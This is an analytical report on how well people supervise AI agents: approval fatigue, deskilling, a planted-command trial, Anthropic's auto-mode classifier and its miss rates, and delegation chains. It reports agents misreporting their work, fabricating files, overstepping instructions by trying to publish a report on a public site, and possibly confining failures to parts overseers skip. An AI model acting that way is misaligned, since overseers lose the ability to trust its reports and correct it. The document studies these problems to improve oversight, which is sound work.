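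Finally, the detection rate is the same in both columns, which is optimistic. The reviewer comes across a harmful action, whether or not she recognises it, about once every three hours with the first agent and about once every 28 hours, or three and a half working days, with the successor. If the longer wait halved her detection rate, she would catch only 0.009 of the successor's harmful actions an hour.

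### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave good reasons to expect a falling detection rate long before AI agents existed. It discusses the operators of industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, pilots. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. But they can't automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks that were too difficult to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The remaining work is therefore harder than before, and the operator is less well prepared for it.

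Bainbridge gives several reasons why operators who mostly monitor become less prepared to take over. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often, and they gain that knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. She feared that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Manual operators also sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

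Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply directly to an AI agent's log, which is full of activity, but harmful entries in it can be just as rare as events on such a display.

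Her most radical point is that the monitor's task may be impossible in principle. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions as they happen. A person who can't work through the decisions at that speed can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company chose the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

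This argument applies to only some of an agent's work. A person who is slower and less able than the agent can still be a useful supervisor when checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, the head of the research group can check in seconds that a flight leaves on the right day, even though the agent took many steps to find it. But she would struggle to check whether the agent picked the best of two hundred grant opportunities unless she read them all.

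Automation can conceal its own failures, too. A control system that keeps correcting for a growing fault will hold the readings steady until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent that works around every obstacle and then delivers a tidy summary may similarly hide problems. Bainbridge added that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and at a pace that people can follow. AI development seems to be moving in the opposite direction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

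Bainbridge recommended that systems shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Many AI agents can do this because tasks such as writing a report can be paused partway through, unlike flying an aircraft. For other systems, she recommended that operators practice controlling them by hand or in a simulator. She observed that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least experience of intervening.

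### When the user is also the overseer

Supervision is a plant operator's job, but most people who supervise an AI agent are using it to get something else done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that such a user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether each step is safe, and anticipating what might go wrong. To do this well, the user would need to follow the agent's plans, tool calls and written reasoning, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read.

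The two roles also conflict. The head of the research group wants her trip booked, and each approval request delays it. As overseer, she should slow down just when, as a user, she would rather click "approve" and get back to her research.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about skill, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to AI get less practice at finding evidence, weighing alternatives and building up knowledge, and they need these abilities to tell when the agent is wrong. Newcomers may never develop these abilities.

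That slogan goes a little further than the argument supports. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite measures what happens to people's thinking when they use AI for a task such as writing an essay. It doesn't separate the effect of overseeing an agent from the effect of no longer doing the work oneself. If people lose skill mainly through lack of practice, an overseer who still does some of the work by hand should keep much of that skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, which suggests that they don't regard the decline as inevitable.

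They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, often in the middle of a plan already under way. They add that agents may be changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is more convincing, because using search engines gives people no practice at following a plan as it unfolds. But it shows only that adapting will be harder, and users who have experienced a serious mistake or two may well become more careful.

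### Could careless approval train worse agents?

A careless approval affects the task at hand, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a way it might also affect later agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents in use by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would have read it and rejected it. That approval is misleading feedback, and the developer may not be able to distinguish it from the useful feedback of an alert overseer.

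Suppose the Secretary Agent attaches a short summary to each draft reply. Late in the day, its principal approves confident summaries at once but hesitates over those that mention a doubt. If the developer trains on approval as a sign of success, the next version will tend to write more confident summaries that mention fewer doubts. Its principal will then have less information to judge the drafts by and approve them even more readily. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever the approval that developers measure differs from what they want, which is a correct action that somebody has examined properly.

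Human control could weaken further if training teaches a model which failures people tend to notice. An agent that could predict which parts of its work an overseer would skip could confine its failures to those parts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from the people they worked for, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't demonstrate the whole of it. They do have evidence for parts of it, including that users prefer models that flatter them and that people who oversee agents fall back on shortcuts. The loop also requires developers to train on approvals from ordinary use without filtering out the careless ones, and outsiders can't easily tell how much developers do this. Some developers are replacing human feedback with feedback from other AI models, which Mitchell and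 colleagues count as one more reason not to rely on people to correct an agent's training. This change would also give careless approvals less influence over the next model.

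## How well do people supervise AI agents in practice?

Programmers were the first people to use AI agents in large numbers, so most of the evidence on supervision comes from coding. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. On a cautious setting, it shows a permission prompt before each action and goes ahead only if the user approves, which puts the user in the loop in the strict sense. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent continue without asking, and they are then on the loop only if they watch what it does.

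### What users approve, reject and interrupt

People who have used an agent for longer approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Newcomers interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.)

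Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action beforehand seldom need to interrupt the agent, but if they let it run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

People are also less involved in more complicated work. Anthropic looked at agents that its customers had built on its models, and used Claude to classify what each agent was doing. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't see.

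Users reject an agent's plans much more often than its individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans.

The 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence by itself of poor supervision, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. If one in a hundred were a bad idea, an ideal supervisor would approve 99 per cent of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent. The actual rate is lower than both, but it doesn't show whether people refuse the right commands.

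The figure for plans is more informative, because it shows that users often say no when they have an opinion. Users know better than anyone whether a plan fits what they want, but they may have no idea whether a command is safe. For example, the head of a research group can tell at once whether she wants her agent to answer journalists, but perhaps not whether a change to her mail filters will lose messages. This gives some support to Baum and colleagues' view that supervisors should do much of their work before the agent starts. The figure doesn't prove that people review plans well, since a user can reject a good plan merely because they prefer another approach.

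Many users get rid of approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had at least one rule so broad that it allowed practically anything. Some may not have realised this, because a rule that lets the agent run any Python program sounds limited, even though such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

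### What supervision consists of

Records of clicks leave out most of what supervisors do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight:

- **A priori control.** Before handing over a task, developers choose the agent's settings and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
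- **Co-planning.** Developer and agent draft a plan together and divide the task into small pieces. If the agent keeps missing the point, the developer may write the crucial lines of code.
- **Real-time monitoring.** Developers watch the agent work and step in when it goes off course.
- **Post hoc review.** Developers check the finished code, test it and send it back for corrections.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, and they rarely monitored it in real time. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Stepping in also worked badly. One developer said that once an agent had gone astray, giving it the right information didn't help, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and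 start again. That gave the developer less control than a human on the loop is supposed to have.

The effort developers put into review depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Careful review was slow, because developers found the agent's code slower to read than their own and felt they had to reread everything after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else.

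The developers therefore took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. They also trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work, which is when an independent check would be most useful. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

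Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. But complaints from other users suggest how the shortcuts can fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 11.5 per cent of these reports, the agent had departed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. In another 10.3 per cent, it had misreported its own actions, typically by claiming to have done something it hadn't. Because these are shares of complaints, they don't measure how often agents fail, but they do show that an agent can produce bad work even when its plan is good and its summary is reassuring.

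The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which are riskier to leave unmonitored.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The figure does not show how closely those people reviewed the changes.

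### A test with planted commands

Researchers can measure how many dangerous actions people catch only if they know which actions are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

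The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, in which a separate classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

A reviewer with such a low detection rate would catch very few harmful actions. The hypothetical reviewer who checked 30 per cent of an agent's 600 actions an hour, and recognised half of the harmful ones she read, caught one about every five and a half hours. At the testers' detection rate, she would catch one every twenty hours.

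The testers also caught almost nothing that the automated check had missed. Of the 116 commands that got past the check, they stopped six. If a company used the check and then had a person approve whatever it let through, results like these would raise the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. (A person who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more carefully than the testers did, of course.)

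The largest doubt about the trial is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a folder, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. They also didn't know the project, so they were less likely to recognise an important file. A developer who stood to lose a month's work might well check a delete command more carefully. These differences suggest that 13.6 per cent underestimates the rate for people supervising their own agents.

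The figure may also be too high. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. They also saw prompts for only one session, while a regular user sees them for months and has deadlines to meet.

The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a developer would catch on an important project. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. But careless testers could still explain it, since someone who clicks without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and such testers may therefore have answered a disproportionate share of the late prompts.

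A fair comparison would also count false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be unusable. Anthropic published how many dangerous commands the testers and the automated check stopped in the trial, but not how many harmless ones each refused.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were working on their own projects. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the trial. But users chose the setting themselves, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky. Those sessions would contain more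 harm even if the users were just as careful.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also pointed out that the automated check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

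### Mistakes in finished work

Supervisors who don't review each action can still check the result, which gives them more time and a complete piece of work to examine. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers and a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Although participants were told that the supplied checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't prove the code was correct, they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

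Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Self-reported thoroughness was a better indicator than confidence, since participants who said they had checked more thoroughly than usual were more likely to have found the defect.

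In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did often failed to reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code for keeping a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions didn't reveal the mistake, and neither did asking the agent to check its work. A participant could have exposed it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then have been zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

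Feedback seemed to help. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before that and 18 of 35 afterwards. Their checks were better aimed in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail had a less lasting effect. The extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to vanish after one correct task, but this finding is based on a group of only six people. Overall, participants caught about four in ten hidden defects, whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. The success rate ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest defect to 75 per cent for the easiest, so a different selection of defects could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

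If people look in the wrong places, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this, each with 12 people and an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's ordinary display is a long log of its steps, with screenshots and summaries.

In the opening study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

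The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each design came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a number. The developers had similarly judged finished code by its plan.

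In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the log, linked each item to its evidence, and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, which is too small a difference to mean much. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

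The new display made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. The green ticks on the checklist may explain this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the log listed it as complete, even if the log was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The result is still a reason for designers not to assume that users who feel better informed will supervise better.

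### The failures people expect to miss

These experiments used mistakes that a participant could in principle find within minutes. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about a wider range of failures, using short scenarios based on the Reddit reports. The more serious participants thought a type of failure was, the harder they expected it to be to notice. They rated bypassing a security control, for example, as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are expectations, and the study did not test whether participants would miss such failures.

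The same study gives a reason to distrust what users say about their own agents. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only about half of the participants described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Reading scenarios about such failures reminded them of many more. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered its user or apologised too much had experienced this, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it before. If people decide how closely to watch an agent by recalling its failures, they will miss many of those they experienced and all of those they never noticed.

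### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, however. If working with AI makes people less skilled, it should therefore also make them worse supervisors. One person interviewed for the same project said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

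The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The study compares examinations that doctors did without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

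The doctors were experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, and the drop appeared within months. However, the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop. The doctors were also doing the examination themselves, with an AI pointing things out, rather than supervising an agent. Their ability to search a mostly normal picture for something rare seems to have declined, and people do something similar when they read an agent's log.

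The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they continued to examine some patients without the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers keep doing some of the work by hand, but occasional practice may not be enough, or it may help only with feedback.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding what is wrong with code), which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

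This was a randomised trial, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But it covered a single short session with a chat assistant, and it measured failure to learn new skills rather than loss of existing ones. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code and moved on.

Together the studies match Bainbridge's worries that experienced plant operators would lose their skills and that the next generation would never acquire them. Neither study followed people who supervise agents for a living or lasted long enough to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears when people adjust.

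### More selective, or just less?

Experienced users turn off the prompts but interrupt more often. They may have learned where their attention is useful, or they may simply be less attentive.

Anthropic favours the first interpretation, and some of its data support it. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or make a correction, which is what an attentive supervisor would do. Approving each action also adds little protection when most actions are harmless, and only 0.8 per cent of tool calls by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. Programmers can usually test code and compare it with the previous version before releasing it, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the result. The median turn also lasts only about 45 seconds, after which the user can see what the agent has done.

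But interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance. In 17 per cent of cases, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Even these users interrupt only 9 per cent of turns, and a single turn can include many actions. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so a user who checks only at the end of one can leave the agent unsupervised for more than 45 minutes.

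The comparison may not even show that people changed their behaviour. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and any of them who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February must have averaged about five a day. Users this active may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good news about the agent, but it isn't evidence that staff were supervising it more skilfully.

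In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill was associated with finding hidden defects, but experience with AI agents was not. This suggests that using agents doesn't teach people where to look for mistakes. However, the study was small and its tasks were short, so it can't rule out a benefit that takes months of work on one project to develop.

Mittal and colleagues' survey supports either reading. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. They also tended to respond by writing better instructions and checking more by hand, while the others were more likely to propose restricting what the agent may do. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, began routinely reading the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary,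 which is an example of selective supervision working well. But people could report only the failures they had noticed, and any they missed could not have made them more careful.

There is fairly good evidence that people move their attention from single actions to plans and results, but poor evidence that they then catch enough problems. In most tests of detection, people missed more than half of what they were looking for. The field data and the experiments also measure different things. The most direct way to decide between the two readings would be to plant mistakes in the everyday work of new and experienced users and count how many each group finds, but nobody has done this yet.

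Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and its trial with the testers supports this. It proposes that regulators focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That aim is more sensible but harder to enforce, because someone with a working stop button and a full log may never use either.

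## What happens when AI checks, delegates and decides?

In the usual picture of human oversight, a person assigns the work, approves the risky steps and makes the final decision. AI systems have begun to do all three, checking other agents' actions, assigning tasks to software and people, and taking part in decisions that groups of humans used to make.

### An AI that approves another AI's actions

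Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person who answers permission prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, and presented it as a middle path between approving every command and switching off the checks. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week.

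The company's documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, gives the order in which Claude Code now handles each action:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A user can allow a command, forbid it, or require a prompt for it. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run whatever code it liked.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files in the project folder, with some exceptions for protected files.
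3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Once the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

The last step needs a person who is there to answer. When a company runs the agent as an automated job with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

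In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this and left the employee to decide what to do next.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations of those commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Human supervisors, by contrast, often judge an action by the agent's account of it.

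In the version that Anthropic described in March, a quick filter flagged anything suspicious and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions. On 10,000 actions from the work of Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent.

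In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who types "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Under the current rules, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch of the project the agent would overwrite. Each approval normally covers only one action.

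Prohibitions work more easily. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared copy until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban can be lost when a session grows long and the software condenses older messages. A written rule is not lost this way. Auto mode therefore moves the user's work from answering prompts to writing clear instructions and rules beforehand, which is roughly what Baum and colleagues recommended.

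### Do people lose sight of the work?

Anthropic's safety case for auto mode rests largely on people being poor at the job the classifier takes over, as the company's trial with paid testers suggested they are. Users who approved everything without reading give up very little, but Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for those who read every command. As the default, auto mode applies to both groups. Careful users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but only if they know the setting exists and think it worth changing.

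A permission prompt also shows the user what the agent is doing. A user who approves every command may still notice from the prompts that the agent has spent ten minutes in the wrong folder. Auto mode notifies the user about the actions it blocks, so the user is less likely to notice the ones that go ahead. It also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. Nuro, which Anthropic cites as a customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has people review the finished code in the morning.

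By then, a harmful pattern may be complete. The classifier's rules mostly cover single dangerous actions, such as deleting shared files or publishing secrets. If the Secretary Agent turned away one student after another, the classifier would probably allow each refusal.

The reply is that users have limited attention, and if they don't have to answer dozens of prompts, they can spend it on plans and results, where they push back far more often. This may well be true, but they will also have more results to check. Anthropic found that business customers who had adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, all of which need review. Those customers chose to use auto mode, so it may not explain the whole difference.

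### Do the agent and its checker make the same mistakes?

A second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the classifier that checks them misses 11 per cent of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one action in 9,000 is harmful and gets through. If whatever misled the agent also misleads the classifier half the time, the rate rises to one in 2,000.

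The agent and its checker may make related mistakes because they come from the same developer. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. If it is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back on the model running the session, which then reviews its own commands. Hiding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading the classifier, but it can't remove a blind spot that both acquired in training.

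Anthropic's figures are consistent with this worry but do not confirm it. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the agents' own overreaching actions, compared with 11 per cent of the commands that researchers had planted. But Anthropic measured the two at different times, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the sample of overreaching actions was small, at 52 cases. That sample also contains only actions that somebody refused or flagged later, so it would exclude any error that looked reasonable to the agent, the classifier and the user.

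In the trial, the testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed, although one argument for keeping a person as a second check is that people should make different mistakes from an AI.

### An AI that hands out work

Checking gets harder when an agent passes part of its task to someone else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for this. It distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a task into pieces, because a delegator also hands over authority and responsibility, and must decide how to monitor the work and verify the result.

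Either side of a delegation can be a person or an AI. In the Lisbon example, the head of the research group delegates to her AI assistant, which delegates the hotel booking to another AI. If the booking agent then emails the hotel's receptionist to ask for a quiet room, an AI has delegated to a human.

Much of the framework comes from research on human organisations. A manager's **span of control** is the number of workers they can direct effectively. For AI agents, it is the number a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. Tomašev and colleagues don't give a figure, because it depends on the task. Sensitive work needs closer and more expensive oversight than routine work. Delegation between agents can also make a span look smaller than it is. A person who directs ten agents, each of which directs ten more, deals with only ten but has 110 at work.

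An **authority gradient** is a difference in rank, experience or ability so large that people stop communicating properly. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since used it to explain errors in medicine. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and leave too much out of the instructions. The junior person may notice a mistake and not dare to mention it. Tomašev and colleagues expect both problems among AI agents. A capable agent may give a weaker one a task that is too hard for it, and the weaker one may accept because its training inclines it to agree and follow instructions.

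A person can have authority over an agent that is more capable than they are at a task. The head of the research group is in charge, but her agent may have far more information about fares and visa rules. The agent may follow a poor instruction because she outranks it, or she may defer to it when its proposal is poor because it seems better informed.

The **zone of indifference** is the range of instructions that somebody carries out without thinking about whether they should. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and an agent will generally comply with anything inside them. This matters most in long chains of delegation. Suppose the head of the group tells her assistant that she is speaking in Lisbon on Tuesday afternoon and wants to keep the cost down. The assistant asks a travel agent's AI for the cheapest flight arriving on Tuesday.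 That AI tells a booking agent to buy a ticket for a flight that lands at six in the evening. She misses her talk, even though each instruction was harmless and each agent followed it.

Small losses of meaning add up. If each hand-over preserves the original intention 95 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects the mistakes, five hand-overs preserve it only 77 per cent of the time. Long chains of hand-overs also make it harder to say who should be held responsible for the result.

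Tomašev and colleagues want to build what they call "dynamic cognitive friction" into agents. An agent would recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and would then check with the delegator or ask a person. To do this, an agent needs information as well as judgment. The booking agent could not have asked about the talk, because nobody had told it there was one. Passing on the full context would help, but it would also spread her calendar and correspondence among more companies' systems. And if every agent in the chain asks questions, somebody has to answer them, which brings back approval fatigue.

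Auto mode includes a limited version of this friction. When Claude Code's agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper receives the instruction where a user's message would normally go, so any task looks as if a user had authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It also reviews the helper's work at the end, but if it finds a problem, it still delivers the helper's report, with a warning attached.

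The framework's other main safeguard is to delegate only work that somebody can verify. If a result is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator should keep dividing the task until each piece can be checked. This works well for software, where each piece can have its own tests, but less well for the Secretary Agent, because checking individual emails wouldn't show whether the group was still on good terms with its collaborators.

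### Software that manages people

In ride-hailing and logistics, software already assigns jobs to drivers and warehouse workers, puts the jobs in order, measures performance and enforces rules of conduct. Researchers call this algorithmic management. For example, an app may pick a driver's next passenger, and a handheld device may show a warehouse worker the next shelf and time the walk to it.

Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. They conclude that current delegation from AI to humans neglects the welfare of the people who receive the tasks. The link alone doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the software and how much from the targets managers set for it. A human dispatcher with the same targets might be just as hard on drivers.

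Still, these jobs show that having a person in a process can add little human control. A parcel stays on its shelf until a worker picks it up, so there is literally a human in the loop. But the worker chose neither the task nor the pace. Any control people have over the process belongs to those who set up the software, and a worker who sees that an instruction makes no sense may have no way to tell them.

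Delegation from AI to humans can also work well. Tomašev and colleagues cite research suggesting that it helps people collaborate with systems that outperform them, because people and machines have different biases and differ in how well they judge their own abilities. They also cite a prediction that AI will direct more human labour and that this could make the economy considerably more productive. They propose that contracts between AI delegators and human workers should protect the worker as strictly as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. Ride-hailing companies could already offer drivers such terms.

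### An AI with a seat on the board

A driver under algorithmic management has lost influence over their own work, but people can also lose influence over decisions they make together. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to measure this loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

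The basic unit of analysis is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can determine the outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

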